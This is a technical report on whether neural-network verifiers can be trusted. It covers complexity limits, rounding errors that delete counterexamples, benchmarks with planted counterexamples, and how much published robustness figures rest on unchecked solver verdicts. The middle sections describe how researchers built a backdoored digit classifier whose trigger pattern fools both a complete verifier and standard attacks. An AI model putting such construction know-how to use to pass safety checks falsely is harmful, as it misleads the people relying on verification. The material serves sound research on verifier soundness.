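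Using these functions for a MILP verdict requires the leaves, which Gurobi does not export. In *Getting LP sub-problems from a simple LP-based branch and bound*, a thread on the company's forum, Siddharth asked for the variable bounds at each leaf, which a proof would need. He was told that users cannot extract every linear program from Gurobi's tree, but that they could write their own branch and bound and have Gurobi solve the linear programs. In another thread, *Get current BnB node depth*, a Gurobi staff member said that the depth and parent of the current case are not available either. Both replies are several years old. The manual for version 13 describes callbacks, which are functions that the solver calls during its run. They give access to progress figures, the best solution so far and the relaxed solution of the current case, but the manual does not list a complete tree among the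 available data.

Gurobi can reduce an infeasible model to an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any single constraint were removed. The subsystem helps people find mistakes in a model, but it is not evidence for a safety verdict. For a MILP, Gurobi finds the subsystem by solving a series of related MILPs, and its claim that the remaining constraints contradict each other is unchecked too.

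### Is there always something short to attach?

Software design explains part of the gap. Complexity theory sets a limit on what any design could achieve.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean polynomial in the size of the problem. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is in NP, and the obvious certificate is the counterexample itself. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out a gap in an early proof of this by Guy Katz and colleagues. Running the network on a counterexample is quick only if the input has a short description, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange close the gap by fixing every ReLU as on or off, which leaves a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has an optimal solution, it has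 one with polynomially many digits, so a network that has a counterexample also has a short one.

The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that every other problem in NP can be turned into a question about counterexamples. The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. For instance, the clause "p or q or not r" becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - p - q - (1 - r)). This expression equals 0 when p and q are 0 and r is 1, which makes the clause false, and equals 1 for all other combinations of zeros and ones. The expressions for n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses are true, so the network can output n exactly when the formula has a solution. Because the inputs are real numbers, extra neurons have to force them to be 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange had to repair this part of the earlier proof as well.

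A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange show that networks with one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-completeness. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a matching result for the statement "the output is at most t", for every threshold t and every set of inputs that contains an open region. The property in the running example has this form.

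Safety is the opposite question, with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and problems of this kind form the class coNP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several versions of robustness are coNP-complete, which makes them as hard as any problem in that class. If every safe network had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, safety would belong to NP. Because safety is coNP-complete, all of coNP would then belong to NP, and the two classes would be equal. Isac and colleagues note that whether NP = coNP is a major open problem. Most complexity theorists expect that the classes differ, in which case some safe networks have no such certificate in any format.

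Computing an approximate bound is still hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find the worst-case output of a small network applied repeatedly to its own output, even to within an error just below 1/4.

These results concern the worst case as networks grow, so many networks that people want to verify may still have short proofs. The running example needs eight constraints in two groups. If the bounds show that no neuron can switch, a single linear program settles the question. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, and in practice only the neurons that can switch within the input set count toward that number. On one network that classifies digits, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues explored only about two cases per image.

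The complexity results also do not explain why a solver returns no proof after finishing its run. By then it has solved the linear program at every leaf, which produces the Farkas vectors as a by-product. A full record of this work would be roughly as long as the run, and a checker could go through it without searching. If a network had only exponentially long proofs, branch and bound would also take exponentially long, and the verifier would reach its time limit and return "unknown". A "safe" verdict that arrived within an hour therefore has a proof of manageable length, provided that every step was correct.

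### A rounding error that deletes a counterexample

Double precision stores 53 significant binary digits, so between 2^53 and 2^54 it can represent only even numbers exactly. The sum 2^53 + 1 lies midway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule gives 2^53. The computer therefore evaluates (2^53 + 1) - 2^53 as 0 instead of 1. Numerical analysts call this absorption. It depends on the order of the operations, since 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 gives 1. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) uses sums of this kind to detect the order in which a machine adds. The sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 similarly shows the number format, because it gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

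A small network shows what this can do to a verdict. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

- h = ReLU(x)
- g1 = ReLU(2^53) and g2 = ReLU(2^53), two neurons that ignore the input
- y = g1 + h - g2

The two constants cancel, so y equals x. The property is "y is at most 1/2", and every x above 1/2 is a counterexample.

To bound y from above, a verifier takes the largest values of g1 and h and the smallest value of g2. Adding from left to right, it computes (2^53 + 1) - 2^53 and gets 0. Since 0 is less than 1/2, it discards the case. If this case is one leaf in a large tree, the search continues and may well end with "safe". Half of the allowed inputs in the case are counterexamples, but nothing in the output indicates this.

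A tolerance would not catch this error, because the computed bound is below the threshold by 1/2, about 500,000 times the usual feasibility tolerance. If the verifier rounded every upper bound upwards, it would get 2^53 + 2 for the first sum and 2 for y. That bound is loose but valid, and the case would stay open. Evidence for the leaf would also expose the error. In exact arithmetic, the constraints g1 ≤ 2^53, h ≤ 1 and g2 ≥ 2^53 give only y ≤ 1, so a checker that required y ≤ 1/2 would reject the leaf.

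A trained network is unlikely to contain a constant of nine quadrillion. Ordinary additions lose much less, and some lose nothing, but many round their result, and computing a bound takes many additions. These losses matter when the true bound is close to the threshold, which can happen at many leaves of a large tree.

The same error is harmless when it points the other way. Let x lie between 3/4 and 1 in the same network, and let the property be "y is at least 1/2", which is true because y equals x. A verifier that evaluates y at x = 1 from left to right gets 0 and reports a violation. This time there is an input to test. Exact replay gives y = 1, which satisfies the property, and the alarm is over. (A double-precision replay in the same order would repeat the mistake.)

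### Claimed optima

When a verifier uses the solver to find an optimum, the solver returns a solution and a dual bound, but replay can confirm only the solution's value. In the original running example, the solver maximises y and reports a maximum of 1/2 at x = 1/2. Running the network at x = 1/2 does give an output of 1/2, so the true maximum is at least 1/2. The claim that the maximum is at most 1/2 is a safety verdict for every threshold above 1/2 and, like any other safety verdict, it comes with nothing to check.

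The same applies to the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified image, a common measure of robustness. The solver returns a misclassified image and its distance. Anyone can measure the distance and run the network to confirm that the label is wrong, which proves that the network is not robust beyond that distance. Users usually care more about whether all closer images get the right label, and the only evidence they have for that is the solver's dual bound.

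An input can refute a dual bound but cannot confirm it. In the network with the two large constants, the verifier's upper bound of 0 is wrong, and an exact replay of x = 1 would show the error. But someone would have to think of trying x = 1, and the solver's safety verdict gives them no reason to test that input.

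## Have MILP verifiers been shown to call unsafe networks safe?

MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, has declared unsafe networks safe. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that MIPVerify declared safe although half of its allowed inputs were counterexamples. The network with two large constants described above is similar to this one but simpler. Jia and Rinard found misclassified inputs that MIPVerify had ruled out in networks they had trained in the usual way.

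### A network built around a rounding error

The network of Zombori and colleagues takes one number x between 0 and 1 and sorts it into one of two classes:

- A = ReLU(x - 1/2)
- B = ReLU(1 + σ·A), where σ is a number below -2
- C = ReLU(ω·B - ω + 1), where ω is very large
- y1 = C and y2 = 1 - 2C

An input belongs to the first class if y1 is at least y2, and otherwise to the second. For x up to 1/2, A is 0 and B is 1, so the two large terms cancel and C is 1. The outputs are then 1 and -1, so x belongs to the first class. Just above 1/2, B drops below 1, and because ω is large, the sum entering C turns negative almost at once. C is then 0, the outputs are 0 and 1, and x belongs to the second class.

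If ω is 2^54 or more, a program that computes (ω + 1) - ω loses the 1 to absorption, as in the earlier example. It then computes C = 0 for every x, so no input is assigned to the first class. A program that adds the 1 last gets the right answer. Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed network adds it last. The network's creator can arrange this because the verifier receives only the structure and weights and does not control the order of the deployed network's additions. The order inside a commercial solver depends on proprietary heuristics and is hard to control from outside.

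Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to test whether x = 0.75 keeps its class under any change of up to 1, which covers the whole input range. They drew 500 values of σ between -15 and -2 and combined each with 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70. They ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. All three solvers reported every problem as infeasible, so MIPVerify returned "safe" each time.

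A weight of 2^54, or about 1.8·10^16, would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network. Each large weight was therefore spread over 20 or 50 extra layers as a product of many small factors. For ω = 2^54, a typical factor is about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer in every setting with ω above 2^54. At exactly 2^54, all three solvers failed to find a counterexample for between 92% and 99% of the networks, depending on σ and the number of layers.

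### A backdoor in a digit classifier

The same construction can serve as a switch inside a useful network. Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had used in their evaluation. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch turns on and the network shifts its answer by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0.

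That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image. The verification allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, so every test image has a counterexample within the allowed distance. The correct adversarial error, the share of test images that the network can be made to mislabel, is 100%. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. Its verdict was wrong for more than 95% of the test images.

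An attack program would have exposed this backdoor. One standard gradient attack succeeded on more than 30% of the images and another method on more than 90%, and replay would have confirmed the counterexamples they found. The authors then changed the trigger to a pattern of light and dark pixels in a 3 by 3 corner of the image. Both attacks' success rates fell back below 3%, the same as for the original classifier. With this second kind of backdoor, a failed attack would seem to confirm a "safe" verdict that was wrong.

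In preliminary trials of other verifiers, ReluVal, which computes with intervals, handled the small network correctly but could not process the classifier. Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 images it processed on the classifier with the backdoor. Its bounds included infinities and undefined values, so an ordinary programming fault may have contributed. nnenum wrongly declared 180 of 980 images safe and left the rest undecided. RefinePoly, which combines MILP with a bounding method that its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic, was wrong on 33 of 980 images. The authors did no tuning and describe the trials as neither thorough nor systematic.

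### Perturbing the weights

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by a small relative amount ε, such as 10^-9, before verification. The two large terms then no longer cancel and, with ω = 2^54, can differ by tens of millions, so the 1 that rounding used to delete no longer matters. If the difference is positive, C is huge for x below 1/2, and the solver is very likely to detect it. If the difference is negative, C is 0 everywhere, which disables the switch.

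The method's main limitation is that each outcome has a probability of about one half. When the switch is dead, "safe" is a correct verdict about the perturbed copy, but the original network still has its backdoor. One remedy is to verify several independently perturbed copies. With ten copies, the chance that the switch is dead in all of them is about one in a thousand. The other remedy is to approve and deploy the perturbed copy instead of the original.

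A perturbation of 10^-9 left the original classifier's test accuracy at 98.11% and its adversarial error at 4.38%. On perturbed copies whose switch still worked, verification with Gurobi gave the right answer for all the small networks. In the backdoored digit classifier, it revealed the backdoor on 75.85% of the images at ε = 10^-3, 91.03% at 10^-6 and 98.3% at 10^-9, where it still missed the remaining 1.7%.

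The defence targets one kind of error, the exact cancellation of two large numbers, and its authors expect other numerical attacks to be possible. They also considered running the verifier in higher precision than the network. That might stop this attack, but a designer could then build a network whose real behaviour depends on a rounding error that the more precise verifier does not make.

### Misclassified inputs on trained networks

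Jia and Rinard left the trained weights unchanged and searched for unfavourable inputs, so their method does not depend on weights of 10^16, which could be dismissed as unrealistic. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used adversarial training, which shows the network attacked images as it learns, and added a term that discourages neurons from switching on and off. MIPVerify could prove 94.63% of the MNIST test images robust to changes of 0.1 per pixel, and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images robust to changes of 2/255.

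The search starts from an image that MIPVerify has declared robust and looks for a misclassified neighbour in three steps:

1. Darken the image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Adjust the factor until MIPVerify declares the image robust, but no longer does so when the factor is smaller by less than 10^-7.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed neighbour of this darkened image on which the correct label has the smallest lead over its closest rival.
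3. Change small patches of this neighbour at random, by at most 2·10^-7 per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead. Stop when the running network gives a wrong label, or after 1,000 rounds.

Jia and Rinard prove that suitable starting images exist for any continuous network that classifies some input robustly and does not give every input the same label. Between a robust input and one that belongs to another class, the smallest lead changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. The vulnerable images therefore result from having a decision boundary and do not require unusual weights.

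They took 32 images from each collection and tried each with the five PyTorch implementations of convolution mentioned earlier, which makes 320 cases. The search found a misclassified input in 82 of them:

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
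| Graphics card, cuDNN implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, cuDNN Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm does fewer multiplications and makes larger rounding errors, which fits its high counts. The third step was unnecessary in 18 of the 82 cases because the running network already misclassified the neighbour that MIPVerify supplied.

The figure of 82 in 320 measures how well the search worked, not how often a "safe" verdict is wrong, because every starting image had been tuned to lie next to the boundary. In many of the failed searches, the solver became extremely slow on these images and ran out of time before the second step had come close enough to the smallest lead.

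CROWN, a looser, incomplete verifier that only computes bounds, does better on these images. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the darkened ones. Because its bounds are loose, a "safe" verdict usually leaves a large enough margin between the true worst case and the threshold to absorb rounding errors. That margin no longer protects against errors when an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron is exactly at its switching point in the worst case. CROWN concluded that the neuron never turns on, but rounding turned it on in all five implementations and changed the label.

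### Solver error and implementation mismatch

A "safe" verdict can fail in two ways that need different remedies. In a solver error, the real-valued network has a counterexample that the verifier misses. In an implementation mismatch, the verdict may be correct for the real-valued network, but the deployed network violates the property because it rounds its results. Replaying the offending input in exact arithmetic distinguishes the two.

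The small network of Zombori and colleagues is an example of solver error. At x = 1/4, exact arithmetic gives B = 1 and C = ω - ω + 1 = 1, so the input belongs to the first class and is a counterexample to the verdict. The network gives the same result when run as its creator runs it. Zombori and colleagues describe their attack as exploiting a difference between the verifier's order of additions and the network's, but here only the verifier's result is wrong. The same is true of the digit classifier, whose switch uses the weights 10^17 and -10^17.

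Jia and Rinard's evidence points mostly to mismatch between the real-valued network and its implementations. They succeeded on 6 to 25 of the same 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on how the software performed the convolutions, although the real-valued network was the same each time. Solver error may also have contributed. When they used the smallest lead reported by MIPVerify to narrow their search, they allowed for an error of 3·10^-6 in either direction, which is larger than the random changes they made to the pixels. They tested their images on the five implementations and did not evaluate the networks exactly, so some of the 82 images may be counterexamples for the real-valued network too.

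More careful arithmetic in the solver would remove only the first kind of failure. Szász's 2025 work deliberately exploits the second kind, using networks whose behaviour depends on the environment they run in.

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary does not guarantee robustness. For example, one might verify changes of up to 0.1 to claim robustness to changes of up to 0.09999. Nobody has shown that the verifier's error stays below such a margin, and an attacker who controls the weights can scale the scores until the error exceeds it.

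### Planted counterexamples

Both studies targeted rounding errors. An ordinary programming mistake can also produce a wrong "safe" verdict. To detect either kind of error, a tester needs problems whose answers are known in advance. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides such problems by training networks to have known counterexamples.

They generate random inputs with random labels and, for half of these inputs, choose a nearby point that the network is supposed to get wrong. The training loss has two conflicting parts. One pushes the network towards the wrong label at each chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find. The other, adversarial training, removes all the counterexamples that attacks can find. It has to use attacks from up to 300 recent rounds, because no planted counterexample stayed hidden in trials that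 used only the latest attack.

The authors then attacked the networks with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with a second suite of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that these attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, allowing 100 seconds per problem. Any "safe" verdict on one of the 206 problems is certainly wrong, because a counterexample is known.

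| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | Verifiers with false "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fully connected or convolutional | 137 | none |
| ReLU with average pooling | 20 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT |
| Tanh | 18 | Marabou (2023 version) |
| Sigmoid | 11 | none |
| Vision transformer | 20 | Marabou (2023 version) |

On the networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned up to 10 false verdicts in 20 because of a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image by its mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so its bounds were silently wrong for networks where the window moves by less or more. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and the fix was added to both verifiers.

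Marabou's 2023 version declared 10 of the 18 tanh problems and 19 of the 20 transformer problems safe. Its developers suspect a fault in its connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, but the cause remains unknown. In all, Zhou and colleagues found false safety verdicts from three verifiers. One fault was certainly an ordinary bug, and they did not trace any of the false verdicts to rounding.

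The 137 problems without a false verdict are the closest to the MILP setting, but their clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because most runs found no counterexample and ended without a verdict. Faults deliberately inserted into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and tested on four of the plain ReLU networks, also had to be large before they caused a false "safe" verdict. In one experiment, the verifier discarded a random share of the new cases at every step of branch and bound. No false "safe" verdict appeared until that share reached 38%, and some networks required 45%. In another, the verifier's bounds had to shrink by at least 26% before a false "safe" verdict appeared.

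The likely explanation is that a case containing a counterexample never closes. Each split produces at least one new case that stays open, so the search continues until time runs out. If every split leaves two open cases and the verifier discards a share β of them, it keeps 2·(1 - β) on average, and the search ends only when this number is near 1 or below. A verifier that wrongly discards one case in three would therefore run out of time on these problems and appear sound. The benchmark is good at exposing large faults, like the one in auto_LiRPA, but provides little evidence about a rounding error at a single leaf.

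Hidden counterexamples also lose their value as tests once attacks improve, because a verifier that finds the counterexample first never reaches the code that the test was meant to examine. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. The 2026 edition used new networks and mixed in problems that verifiers could prove safe. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 problems.

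### Formulas with known answers

The correct answers in SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that Ladner and colleagues describe, come from logic instead of training. The benchmark consists of 100 random formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. Manino turns every formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using gadgets like those in the hardness proofs described earlier. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs, each between 0 and 1, and c + 2v hidden neurons.

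The first output reaches 1 at an input of zeros and ones exactly when that input solves the formula. The second output is positive whenever any input value lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

In this design, the counterexamples are isolated corners of the input cube. The second output is positive right next to each corner and changes continuously, so it must be exactly 0 at the corner itself. A bound on that output that is even slightly too high would make a verifier miss the counterexample. The benchmark is therefore sensitive to small errors in a way that SoundnessBench is not, although its networks are unlike any that people train for practical use.

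In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the correct answer for all 100 formulas. CORA proved that the 50 unsolvable formulas have no solution, so its one penalty must have been for a formula with a solution. SuperSimple got 14 penalties. The competition also penalises tools that report a violation without a valid counterexample, so these penalties may not have been for false safety verdicts.

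### Errors on ordinary networks

All of these tests use constructed cases, and none gives an error rate for the networks and images that people ordinarily verify. Rounding in a leaf's bound can make the solver miss a violation there only if the resulting error is at least as large as the violation. Suppose a leaf contains an input at which the output exceeds the threshold t by d. Every valid upper bound for the leaf is then at least t + d. The solver closes the leaf only if it computes a bound of t or less, so to close this one, its bound must be wrong by at least d.

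If the solver's error on a trained network is around 10^-6, as Jia and Rinard's allowance for it suggests, rounding in the bounds can hide only counterexamples that break the property by about that much. The leads in their experiments reached 3.7, and few natural images should come within a millionth of the boundary. Zombori and colleagues avoided this limit by choosing weights that make the rounding error as large as the output.

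The argument does not cover every fault. If a neuron bound is slightly too tight, later layers can amplify its effect on the output. A false "infeasible" need not be a borderline case, as Gurobi's example of the rescaled linear program shows. A bug like the one in auto_LiRPA can hide a counterexample of any size.

Researchers have also come across wrong results without trying to provoke them. Jia and Rinard cite two earlier studies in which MIPVerify and Reluplex, another complete verifier, occasionally gave incorrect answers on large benchmarks. In one study, MIPVerify returned undefined values for networks with some of their weights removed. Neither observation includes a figure for how often the problem occurred.

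Some verifiers now look for such faults while they run. ACT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether each neuron's value falls within its computed bounds. Any value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong. This check would probably have exposed the pooling bug, because it requires no counterexample to the property. It can still miss bounds that are wrong for only a few inputs.

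Penalties from the same competition are the closest thing to an error count on more realistic networks. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had 1,982 accepted safety verdicts and one penalty, on SoundnessBench. Five of the 13 tools had no penalties. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on a single set of sentence classifiers, and nnenum had 58, 54 of them on the same set. Most of these tools rely on bound propagation rather than a MILP solver. The penalty counts also combine false safety verdicts with missing counterexamples, and they include a false "safe" only if another tool produced a valid counterexample to the same problem.

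## How much of the published record rests on unchecked safety verdicts?

Papers on robust neural networks often report a verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has declared safe. A verified accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test images means that the verifier gave 9,500 safety verdicts, each a claim that no counterexample exists for that image.

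### One figure taken apart

Tjeng and colleagues report results of this kind for eleven networks. One is a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. MIPVerify reached a verdict on all 10,000 test images. The abstract of Tjeng and colleagues presents this as the first exact figure for a digit classifier under such changes. The adversarial error was 4.38%, so the verified accuracy was 95.62%. In numbers of images, the result breaks down as follows:

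| Test images | Number | Evidence | Can anyone re-check it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 189 | The image itself | Yes |
| Misclassified after a change that a standard attack found | 222 | The changed image | Yes |
| Misclassified after a change that only MIPVerify found | 27 | The changed image | Yes |
| Declared robust | 9,562 | The verifier's result | No |

The network's weights are public, so anyone can run it on the original test images and confirm the 189 errors. A new attack should recover most of the 222. Confirming the last 27 requires either the changed images or another MILP search, but any image that passes replay is sufficient proof for its case, whatever its source. The three groups total 438 images, so the network is robust on at most 95.62% of the test set.

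The claim that the network is robust on at least 95.62% of the images consists of 9,562 safety verdicts, which MIPVerify obtained with Gurobi 7.5.2. The abstract says that the verifier found a "certificate of robustness" for each of these images, but this means only that the verifier concluded the network was robust there, since Gurobi exports no proof. Without the safety verdicts, the robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 95.62%. Running MIPVerify again would take about ten hours on eight processors and would only repeat the claim. Readers can't detect a problem from the number either, since MIPVerify later reported the same adversarial error, 4.38%, for the backdoored version that Zombori and colleagues built.

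### What the 9,562 verdicts depend on

Most of the work behind these verdicts happened before the final MILP. MIPVerify took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, with 3.44 spent computing neuron bounds and 0.08 solving the final problem. It first used interval arithmetic, then solved linear programs to tighten the bounds for neurons that were still undecided. On average, the bounds ruled out between six and seven of the nine wrong labels and left only about 121 of the 4,804 neurons undecided.

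Over the whole test set, the other neurons account for about 47 million claims that a particular neuron cannot switch. The final MILP includes all of them as unchecked assumptions.

Gurobi finished the search without branching for more than 95% of the images, and the largest tree had 1,387 cases. Farkas vectors for trees of this size would have been easy to store, so most of a complete proof would have consisted of justifications for the neuron bounds. Other networks in the same paper needed far more branching. One with the same architecture but different training averaged about 750 cases per image, with a maximum of 50,360.

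Tjeng and colleagues also ran their verifier with two open-source solvers. The adversarial error was between 4.30% and 4.82% with Cbc, and between 3.50% and 7.30% with GLPK. These are ranges because the solvers ran out of time on some images. Both ranges contain 4.38%. Cbc returned safe verdicts for 9,518 images, almost as many as Gurobi.

This agreement is only weak support, because the totals do not show whether the solvers agreed on each image, and all three used the same encoding. Gurobi and GLPK made the same mistake on the networks of Zombori and colleagues.

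Kolter and Wong's own method, which bounds the network's output through the dual of a linear program, provides somewhat more independent support. It had already put the adversarial error at no more than 5.82%, which corresponds to 9,418 safe images. For at least 144 other images, only the MILP approach produced a safety verdict.

Recent figures have the same structure. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers that α,β-CROWN checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of them, trained on CIFAR-10, classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, which consists entirely of safety verdicts. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images, but these count against the network, so they do not inflate the certified accuracy. By subtraction, the verifier found counterexamples for about 10.9% of the images, all of which the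 network otherwise classifies correctly. Anyone who has those counterexamples can replay them.

Across the six classifiers there are about 25,300 such verdicts. The eleven networks of Tjeng and colleagues add about 80,800.

### Solvers and arithmetic in current tools

Many verifiers still call an LP or MILP solver at some point. The table is based on descriptions the tools' developers supplied for the 2026 competition. Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can take.

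| Tool | LP or MILP solver | Main method | Stated control of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks | Bound propagation on graphics processors, in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point | None |
| Vibecheck | Gurobi; MILP is one of several techniques | Bound propagation, zonotopes and star sets, with branch and bound on graphics processors | None |
| NeuralSAT | Gurobi, for linear programs | Logical search combined with bounds on neurons | None |
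| Bright | Gurobi; some cases go to a MILP solver | Bound propagation on graphics processors | None |
| n2v | HiGHS, for linear programs | Star sets and zonotopes | None |
| nnenum | GLPK for linear programs, optionally Gurobi | Star sets on ordinary processors | None |
| PyRAT | None mentioned | Zonotopes, with branch and bound | Yes, on ordinary processors |

The option to replace GLPK with Gurobi in nnenum already appears in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. Vibecheck is new and came second in 2026. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties in the main track, but relying on its safety verdicts means trusting a large body of recent, machine-written code as well as Gurobi.

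Because the best tools now rely mainly on bound propagation, they return many "unsat" answers without using a MILP solver. Ladner and colleagues count answers by tool rather than by method, so their report does not show how many.

### Why bound propagation leaves the same gap

Linear bound propagation encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below, and combines these lines through the network. In the running example, the line above the first neuron is (x + 1)/2. Below the second neuron, any line s·(x - 1/2) with a slope s between 0 and 1 is valid. Since y = h1 - h2, this gives

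y ≤ (x + 1)/2 - s·(x - 1/2)

For s = 0, the largest value of the right-hand side on the allowed inputs is 1, and for s = 1 it is 3/2. For s = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is 3/4, the same as from the LP relaxation. The α-CROWN method, which α,β-CROWN uses, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It doesn't need to find the best slopes, because every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, just as every suitable list of multipliers does in weak duality. If the bound is not good enough, branch and bound follows.

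In principle, the slopes and the list of splits would be enough for a separate program to recompute every bound in exact arithmetic, provided that it also checked the neuron bounds from which the upper lines come. In an ordinary run, however, the tool reports "unsat" and supplies none of this. (Proof-producing verifiers are an exception.)

Rounding can also make the computed bound too low. In single precision, which suits graphics processors, each rounding error can be about 500 million times as large as in the double precision that MILP solvers use. Avoiding the MILP solver means no longer having to trust its tolerances, presolve and proprietary code, but rounding and programming errors can still occur. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was an error in this kind of bound calculation.

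Some tools' "unsat" results are not meant as proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports "unsat" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", and the 2026 competition recorded 204 of them. NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

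### Tools that claim to control rounding

On CPUs, PyRAT keeps its bounds valid by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the 2025 competition report, its developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction, and the tool ran on a machine without a GPU. The 2026 description limits the claim to "on CPU", and the tool ran on a machine that also had a GPU. PyRAT uses GPUs for larger ReLU networks, so the claim does not cover all of its 2026 safety verdicts.

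The limit comes from PyTorch, the software library that PyRAT's graphics-processor mode relies on. PyTorch gives programs no control over the direction of rounding, as Tsao and Talbot pointed out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026). They tested several verifiers on nine problems from SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, with a time limit of five minutes each. They switched off the attacks that normally look for counterexamples before the tools attempt a proof, so the tools had to rely on their proof methods.

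PyRAT gave two wrong answers on GPUs, both "unsat" for small formulas that have a solution. With controlled rounding on a CPU, it gave no wrong answers but solved only one of the nine problems in time, because switching the rounding direction so often is slow. α,β-CROWN also returned "unsat" for both formulas on a CPU. On a GPU, it returned "unsat" for one and "unknown" for the other. In the competition, where attacks are allowed, α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark without an error, so the attacks may have hidden the fault.

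The experiment is small and comes from a paper presenting a competing solver, JET, which controls rounding on graphics processors too. The paper does not trace the wrong answers to rounding, and a different bug could have caused them. JET gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine problems, both by finding a counterexample. It never returned "unsat", so the test provides little evidence about how reliable its safety verdicts are.

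Tsao and Talbot also mention older bound-propagation tools that round in the safe direction. These tools typically call a MILP solver when their bounds are too loose, and safe rounding may then no longer protect the result. RefinePoly, one of the verifiers that the backdoored classifier fooled, combines bound propagation with a MILP solver in this way.

### How many published results are wrong?

Tsao and Talbot do not say how many published results wrong safety verdicts have affected. Neither do Zombori and colleagues, Jia and Rinard, or Zhou and colleagues, all of whom demonstrated such verdicts.

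Wrong verdicts are difficult to count because papers usually report only an overall figure, such as 95.62%, which does not show how close each image came to the threshold. If papers also listed the verifier's bound for every image, readers could at least pick out the cases that an error of 10^-6 might reverse. Ordinary networks probably have few of these, and one wrong verdict in 10,000 changes the verified accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. However, a bug in the encoding or the neuron bounds could affect thousands of images.

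The direction of the error, at least, is certain. A false "safe" verdict always makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Verdicts about controllers and aircraft

Some applications cannot tolerate a single wrong verdict, such as proving the stability of a controller like the program that keeps a drone level. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of the system a number, much like an energy. If this number falls along every possible path in a region, the system settles into its resting state. The verifier has to show that no state in the region breaks this condition, and missing even one that does can invalidate the whole stability claim.

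The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the report by Ladner and colleagues contains 80 problems of this type for a simplified quadrotor drone. Each covers a ring of states in which the Lyapunov function lies between two values. The ring excludes the states closest to rest, where the function's decrease shrinks towards zero and rounding errors would matter most. A second small network approximates the drone's physics, so even a correct verdict applies only to that approximation.

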